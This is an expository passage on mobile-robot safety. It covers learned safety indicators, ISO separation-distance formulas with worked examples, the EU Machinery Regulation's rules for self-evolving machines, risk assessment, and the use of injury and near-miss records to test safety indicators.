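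A learned failure set adds another source of error, which an ordinary calibration test can miss. Suppose 10 per cent of runs end in a spill, but the classifier recognises only four spills in five. A network trained on the classifier's labels will predict 8 per cent, and a test using the same labels will also measure 8 per cent. The test needs an independent record of what happened. Nakamura and colleagues counted spilled sweets, and Kim and colleagues used an infrared camera for the wax, but a robot at work in a home may have only its own classifier.

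The LEASH score lies between 0 and 1, unlike the safety value in Nakamura and colleagues' filter, but it hasn't been shown to be a probability. It has no stated horizon, and Zhu and colleagues didn't compare it with how often harm occurred. The gates for instructions and actions require a score above 0.5, while the gate for opening the gripper or pouring requires only 0.3. If the score were the probability of a safe outcome, the lower threshold would let the arm release a knife when the chance of harm was 69 per cent.

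The two approaches could still complement each other. The latent filter checked the Skittles arm 15 times a second, but only for the one failure it had learned. A LEASH gate can recognise many kinds of hazard but takes 1.5 to 2 s, which is acceptable only if the robot can stop and wait. Nakamura and colleagues suggest using vision-language models to label the training images, which would let a fast filter learn more kinds of failure. The filter would then miss the kinds of hazard that the labeller misses, and a labeller that missed hazards as often as Sotomi and colleagues' system would leave about one in six unmarked.

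## Observation of robots in service

A warehouse robot that works among people usually has a much simpler safety system than a learned filter. A safety laser scanner near the floor monitors an area around the robot, the *protective field*. If anything enters the field, the safety controller cuts the drive and applies the brakes, without having to recognise what it is. A faster robot needs more room to stop, so the controller switches to larger preset fields as the speed rises.

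To certify such a system, the manufacturer has to show that it rarely fails dangerously. Safety scanners typically reach performance level d of the standard ISO 13849-1, which allows on average less than one dangerous fault per million hours. Engineers calculate this rate from the failure rates of the components and the faults that the device's self-tests catch. Showing it with 95 per cent confidence by driving alone would take about three million hours without a dangerous fault. A neural network has no component failure rates to add up, so a learned indicator is hard to certify in the same way.

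The certified figure covers only faults in the equipment. A scanner with no faults can still miss the raised forks of a parked truck, because they are above the plane its laser sweeps.

### The separation distance

The standard ISO 13855 covers the size of the protective field. Its third edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), defines the *separation distance* as the shortest distance at which the sensor must react so that the dangerous movement ends before a person can reach it. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the formula for a stationary machine:

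S = K T + D + Z

K is the speed at which the person approaches, 1.6 m/s for walking and 2 m/s for a reaching arm. T is the total time from detection to standstill. D is the distance a body part can get past the sensor before it reacts, and Z allows for things like measurement errors and weakening brakes.

A robot also moves towards the person while it is stopping. The 2024 edition therefore has a separate calculation for mobile machines, which adds the distance that the machine itself travels:

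S_M = v₀ T − (d/2) t_m² + (a/2) t²

Here v₀ is the robot's speed, d its deceleration, t_m the braking time, a its possible acceleration and t the response time of the safety controls. If the robot isn't accelerating and T contains no extra tolerance, then t_m = v₀/d and T = t + t_m, and the formula becomes

S_M = v₀ t + v₀²/(2d)

The last term is the stopping distance from the braking example. In the table, the robot brakes at 2 m/s², its safety controls respond in 0.2 s, and D and Z are assumed to total 0.3 m.

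| Robot's speed | Person walks | Robot travels | Allowances | Separation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.72 m | 0.16 m | 0.30 m | 1.18 m |
| 1 m/s | 1.12 m | 0.45 m | 0.30 m | 1.87 m |
| 2 m/s | 1.92 m | 1.40 m | 0.30 m | 3.62 m |

Subtracting S from the actual gap gives a safety value for a robot that can only brake in a straight line and a person who may walk towards it at 1.6 m/s. The value is zero at the edge of the protective field. The guarantee is the one Fraichard describes, that the robot will be at rest if anyone touches it. With his figures (a person moving at 1 m/s and no delay or allowances), the formula gives the same 2 m. Ordinary warehouse robots therefore already use a worst-case reachability calculation, which an engineer does in advance with a few lines of algebra.

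The scanner then reduces the result to yes or no. The robot stops for a person walking away from it just as it does for one walking towards it, and it can't swerve instead of braking. It also has to slow down where there is little free space ahead. With 1.5 m of clear floor ahead, the robot in the table may drive no faster than 0.74 m/s.

ISO 13855 also defines a less rigid safety function, *speed and separation control*, which changes the machine's speed or path to keep the separation distance from a person's detected position. This function is close to a safety filter. It needs a sensor that can locate people reliably, whereas a protective field only needs a sensor that can detect that something is there.

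### Where the formula can fall short

The standard doesn't cover running, jumping or falling, and it applies only to protecting people aged 14 and over. If somebody runs into the 3.62 m field at 4 m/s, straight towards the robot, they collide after about 0.63 s, with the robot still moving at 1.1 m/s. These omissions may be acceptable in a warehouse with trained staff, but they aren't in a shopping centre.

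The stopping time is another source of error. According to Pilz, engineers who measure it do so ten times and use the longest result. If stopping times vary at random, the next stop has a 1 in 11 chance of taking longer than all ten. Engineers therefore need to add a tolerance to the measured value, and the tests should include the heaviest load and the most slippery floor.

The formula for S_M, as Pilz prints it, can also give too low a value for a robot that is still speeding up. For example, a robot moving at 2 m/s that accelerates at 1 m/s² during the 0.2 s response time starts braking at 2.2 m/s and travels 1.63 m in all. The formula gives 1.41 m because it leaves out the extra speed during braking. Using the highest speed the robot can reach before it brakes avoids the error.

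### Current editions of the standards

A standard for a particular type of machine takes precedence over the general formula. For warehouse robots, that standard is ISO 3691-4, which covers driverless industrial trucks. The withdrawn first edition, ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2020), listed autonomous mobile robots among its examples. The scope of the second and current edition, ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), notes that the condition of the operating zone significantly affects safety, and an annex specifies how to prepare the zone. A robot's safety record therefore partly depends on the building it works in.

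ISO 13482 covers service robots outside industry and medicine, such as those in hotels and shops. The 2014 edition was still in force in June 2026, when ISO's *Robotics* listed its replacement as a final draft awaiting approval.

The current edition of ISO 12100, the general standard for assessing the risks of machinery, dates from 2010. Two drafts of a new edition received negative votes, according to *ISO 12100 Revision, Evolution, and Conflict with Regulation* (2026), a presentation by the consultancy IBF Solutions. A third draft followed in July, and comments are due by 14 September 2026, according to *Safety of machinery* (2026), a listing by DIN, the German standards institute.

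All these rules work best for a robot that is safe once it has stopped. A humanoid may fall over if its power is cut. In ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026), Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation describes work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively. The committee aims to publish it around May 2028. For such a robot, even an emergency stop is a manoeuvre that can fail, and the safety system has to keep the balance controller running. Learned safety values for falls, such as those from the experiments with four-legged robots, could be more useful here than on a wheeled robot that can simply brake.

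### The EU Machinery Regulation

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or a customer requires them. The EU Machinery Regulation is binding and applies from 20 January 2027, according to the testing company Intertek (2025). The regulation's consolidated text on EUR-Lex (2026) defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of an injury, much as the Risk Indicator does.

Depending on the risk assessment, the Regulation requires autonomous mobile machinery to work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around the edge, to carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby, or both. The rule doesn't set a detection distance or an acceptable probability of failure, so manufacturers will need standards such as ISO 3691-4 for those details.

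Where relevant, the machine also needs a supervisory function that lets a person elsewhere receive warnings, stop or restart the machine, and move it to a safe position. The machine must not be able to operate while this function is inactive. Remote supervision can't replace the robot's own protection, because the control system must perform the safety functions by itself even when the supervisor gives an order.

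The Regulation also requires machines with "self-evolving" behaviour to stay within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning. This would affect filters that update themselves during operation. Of Tonkens and colleagues' two methods, HJ-Patch should be easier to justify, because it can only shrink the safe set.

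The Regulation's list of safety components includes self-evolving components that use machine learning to perform a safety function. This means that lawmakers expect such components, but it does not show that any robot in service already uses one. A network that stops learning before delivery may not count as self-evolving, but it would still come under the list's entry for software that performs safety functions.

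More detailed requirements for AI are due later. An amendment published in July 2026 puts the requirements for high-risk AI in machinery into the Machinery Regulation alone, as explained in *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation. The European Commission still has to write these requirements, and the law firm Taylor Wessing expects them by 2 August 2028 (*The EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Regulation could therefore apply for up to 18 months without them.

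### Risk assessment on a building site

A risk assessment often consists of people agreeing on scores. Belzile, Wanang-Siyapdjie and colleagues describe one in *From Safety Standards to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic Systems Deployment*, for a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled robot, on a building site in Montreal. They rated each danger by the severity of the possible injury, how often people are exposed, how likely the event is, and whether people can avoid the harm. A flow chart turns the four ratings into an index from 1 to 6.

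A collision while driving scored 5. Obstacle sensors and a safety distance between the robot and workers reduced the score to 1. The index is quick to produce and covers dangers that nobody has equations for, but the scores aren't always consistent. A low battery and equipment left on the ground have identical ratings for all four factors, yet the battery scores 5 and the equipment 2. A vehicle crushing the robot scores 6, while the robot's inability to stop scores only 3.

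The list is more useful than the scores, because it can show how many of a site's dangers a reachability indicator would cover. Of the 14 dangers, six concern where things are and how they move:

- a collision while the robot is driving
- the robot overturning
- a vehicle or worker crushing the robot
- obstacles that block the robot
- equipment on the ground
- people arriving from all directions

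The other eight dangers include falling objects, noise, component failures and somebody loading the wrong program. An indicator could cover a few of these if its state included, for example, the battery charge. The count doesn't measure how often each danger causes an injury, and collisions may well cause most injuries.

### Which causes an indicator can detect

The same distinction applies to accidents after they have happened. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

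| Cause | Example | Could a reachability indicator have warned? |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | The robot enters a crossing too fast to stop for a person | Yes, if its model of the braking and the person is right |
| Perception | The scanner's plane passes below a raised fork | No, because the fork is missing from the state |
| Unforeseen hazard | The robot pulls on a loose cable and a monitor falls on someone | No, unless someone has included this in the failure set |
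| Human use | A worker switches off the protective field to clear a jam | No, unless the model includes the switched-off field |

An accident can have several causes. If a robot hits a person who steps out from behind a shelf, an investigator might blame the sensor's limited view or the robot's speed, so classifying accidents by cause is partly a matter of judgement.

Unforeseen hazards are a particular problem for robots that move through ordinary surroundings. *Environmental Hazard Analysis* (Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues, 2014) points out that no method can formally guarantee a complete list of hazards, because a robot's surroundings and working life have no fixed limits. It found that earlier assessments, including one of a robot that helps people stand up and walk, considered only hazards connected with the robot's task, though much of what an autonomous robot does may involve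 things unrelated to its task. It also notes that researchers had removed most real hazards from the mock homes where they tested personal robots.

The proposed remedy is a new set of prompts for analysts to consider such encounters. The prompts can lengthen the list of failures that an indicator covers, but can't show that the list is complete. The error bounds and statistical tests for learned indicators don't address this problem either, because they apply only to a set of failures that has already been specified.

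### Injury and crash records

Official records cover some of the harm robots cause but seldom the exposure, meaning the hours robots work or the distance they travel around people. Employers in the United States must report every work-related death, in-patient hospital admission, amputation and loss of an eye to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, including any that involve mobile robots. These reports leave out bruises, near misses, injuries to passers-by and the number of hours robots worked without an accident.

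In 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration ordered companies to report certain crashes involving driverless cars, whoever was at fault. The reports don't include the distance driven without a crash, but some operators publish their mileage separately, so their crash rates can be calculated. A delivery robot that knocks over a pedestrian on the pavement would normally appear in neither workplace injury records nor these crash reports, because the pedestrian isn't at work and the robot isn't a car.

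Sales figures are a poor substitute for exposure. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports sales of 117,500 transport and logistics robots in 2025. The figure comes from a sample of 238 suppliers of all kinds of service robots, and the federation doesn't scale it up to the whole industry. Together, these robots would work about 118 million hours a year at 1,000 hours each, or 705 million at 6,000 hours each. Ten injuries a year would then mean one per 12 million hours or one per 70 million, before counting robots sold in earlier years.

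Even an accurate injury rate would depend on the building and the people as well as the robot. A robot in a fenced aisle may have a perfect record without its safety system ever having to prevent a collision. To judge the safety system, an analyst would also need to know how often people entered the robot's path and what happened each time.

### Near misses as a test of an indicator

Injuries are rare, so safety researchers also count near misses. A common measure is *time to collision*, the gap divided by the closing speed, which gives the time until impact if nobody brakes or turns. If it reliably predicts injuries, operators can compare sites without waiting for people to get hurt. The Hazard Indicator and the safety value would also have to predict injuries to be used this way. Jha and colleagues' threat indicator predicted accidents in simulated traffic, but that doesn't show that it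 predicts injuries on real roads.

Time-to-collision thresholds for cars don't transfer directly to slower robots. With a stationary obstacle ahead, braking at a m/s² from speed v is just enough when the time to collision is v/(2a). This is about 1 s for a car at 50 km/h that brakes at 7 m/s², and 0.25 s for a robot at 1 m/s that brakes at 2 m/s². The 1.5 s threshold that traffic researchers often use would flag this robot whenever it drove towards a person standing within 1.5 m, although it needs only 25 cm to stop. In a busy aisle, most of the near misses flagged this way would be ordinary encounters.

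The safety value avoids this problem because it accounts for braking, but its link to injuries still needs testing. Suppose a company wants to know whether sites with many low safety values also have more injuries. If the true injury rate at those sites is twice that at an equal number of other sites, the company would need to record about 70 injuries in total to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. At an average of one injury per million robot hours, that would take 70 million robot hours, or 14 years for a fleet of 1,000 robots each working 5,000 hours a year.

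A faster method extrapolates from near misses to contacts. If robots come within 30 cm of a person 1,000 times a month, within 20 cm 100 times and within 10 cm 10 times, the pattern suggests about one contact a month. This assumes that contacts are the extreme end of ordinary encounters, in which the robot or the person reacts a little too late. The method may work for motion errors, but a robot that doesn't detect a person won't brake for them, and such collisions can occur without the near misses needed to predict them.

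The safety system also distorts the comparison. When a scanner stops the robot in time, no injury follows the dangerous reading, and an analyst who looks only at outcomes would count it as a false alarm. A fair test requires an estimate of what would have happened without the stop, for example from a simulation of the rest of the encounter, which again depends on assumptions about how people move.

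The records needed for such a study may soon exist for some robots. For self-evolving machines with software-based safety systems, the text of the Regulation on EUR-Lex requires data on safety-related decisions to be recorded. However, the data have to be kept for only a year, and they serve only to show an authority, on request, that the machine complies with the Regulation. At one injury per million hours, a year of records from the fleet of 1,000 robots would contain about five injuries.
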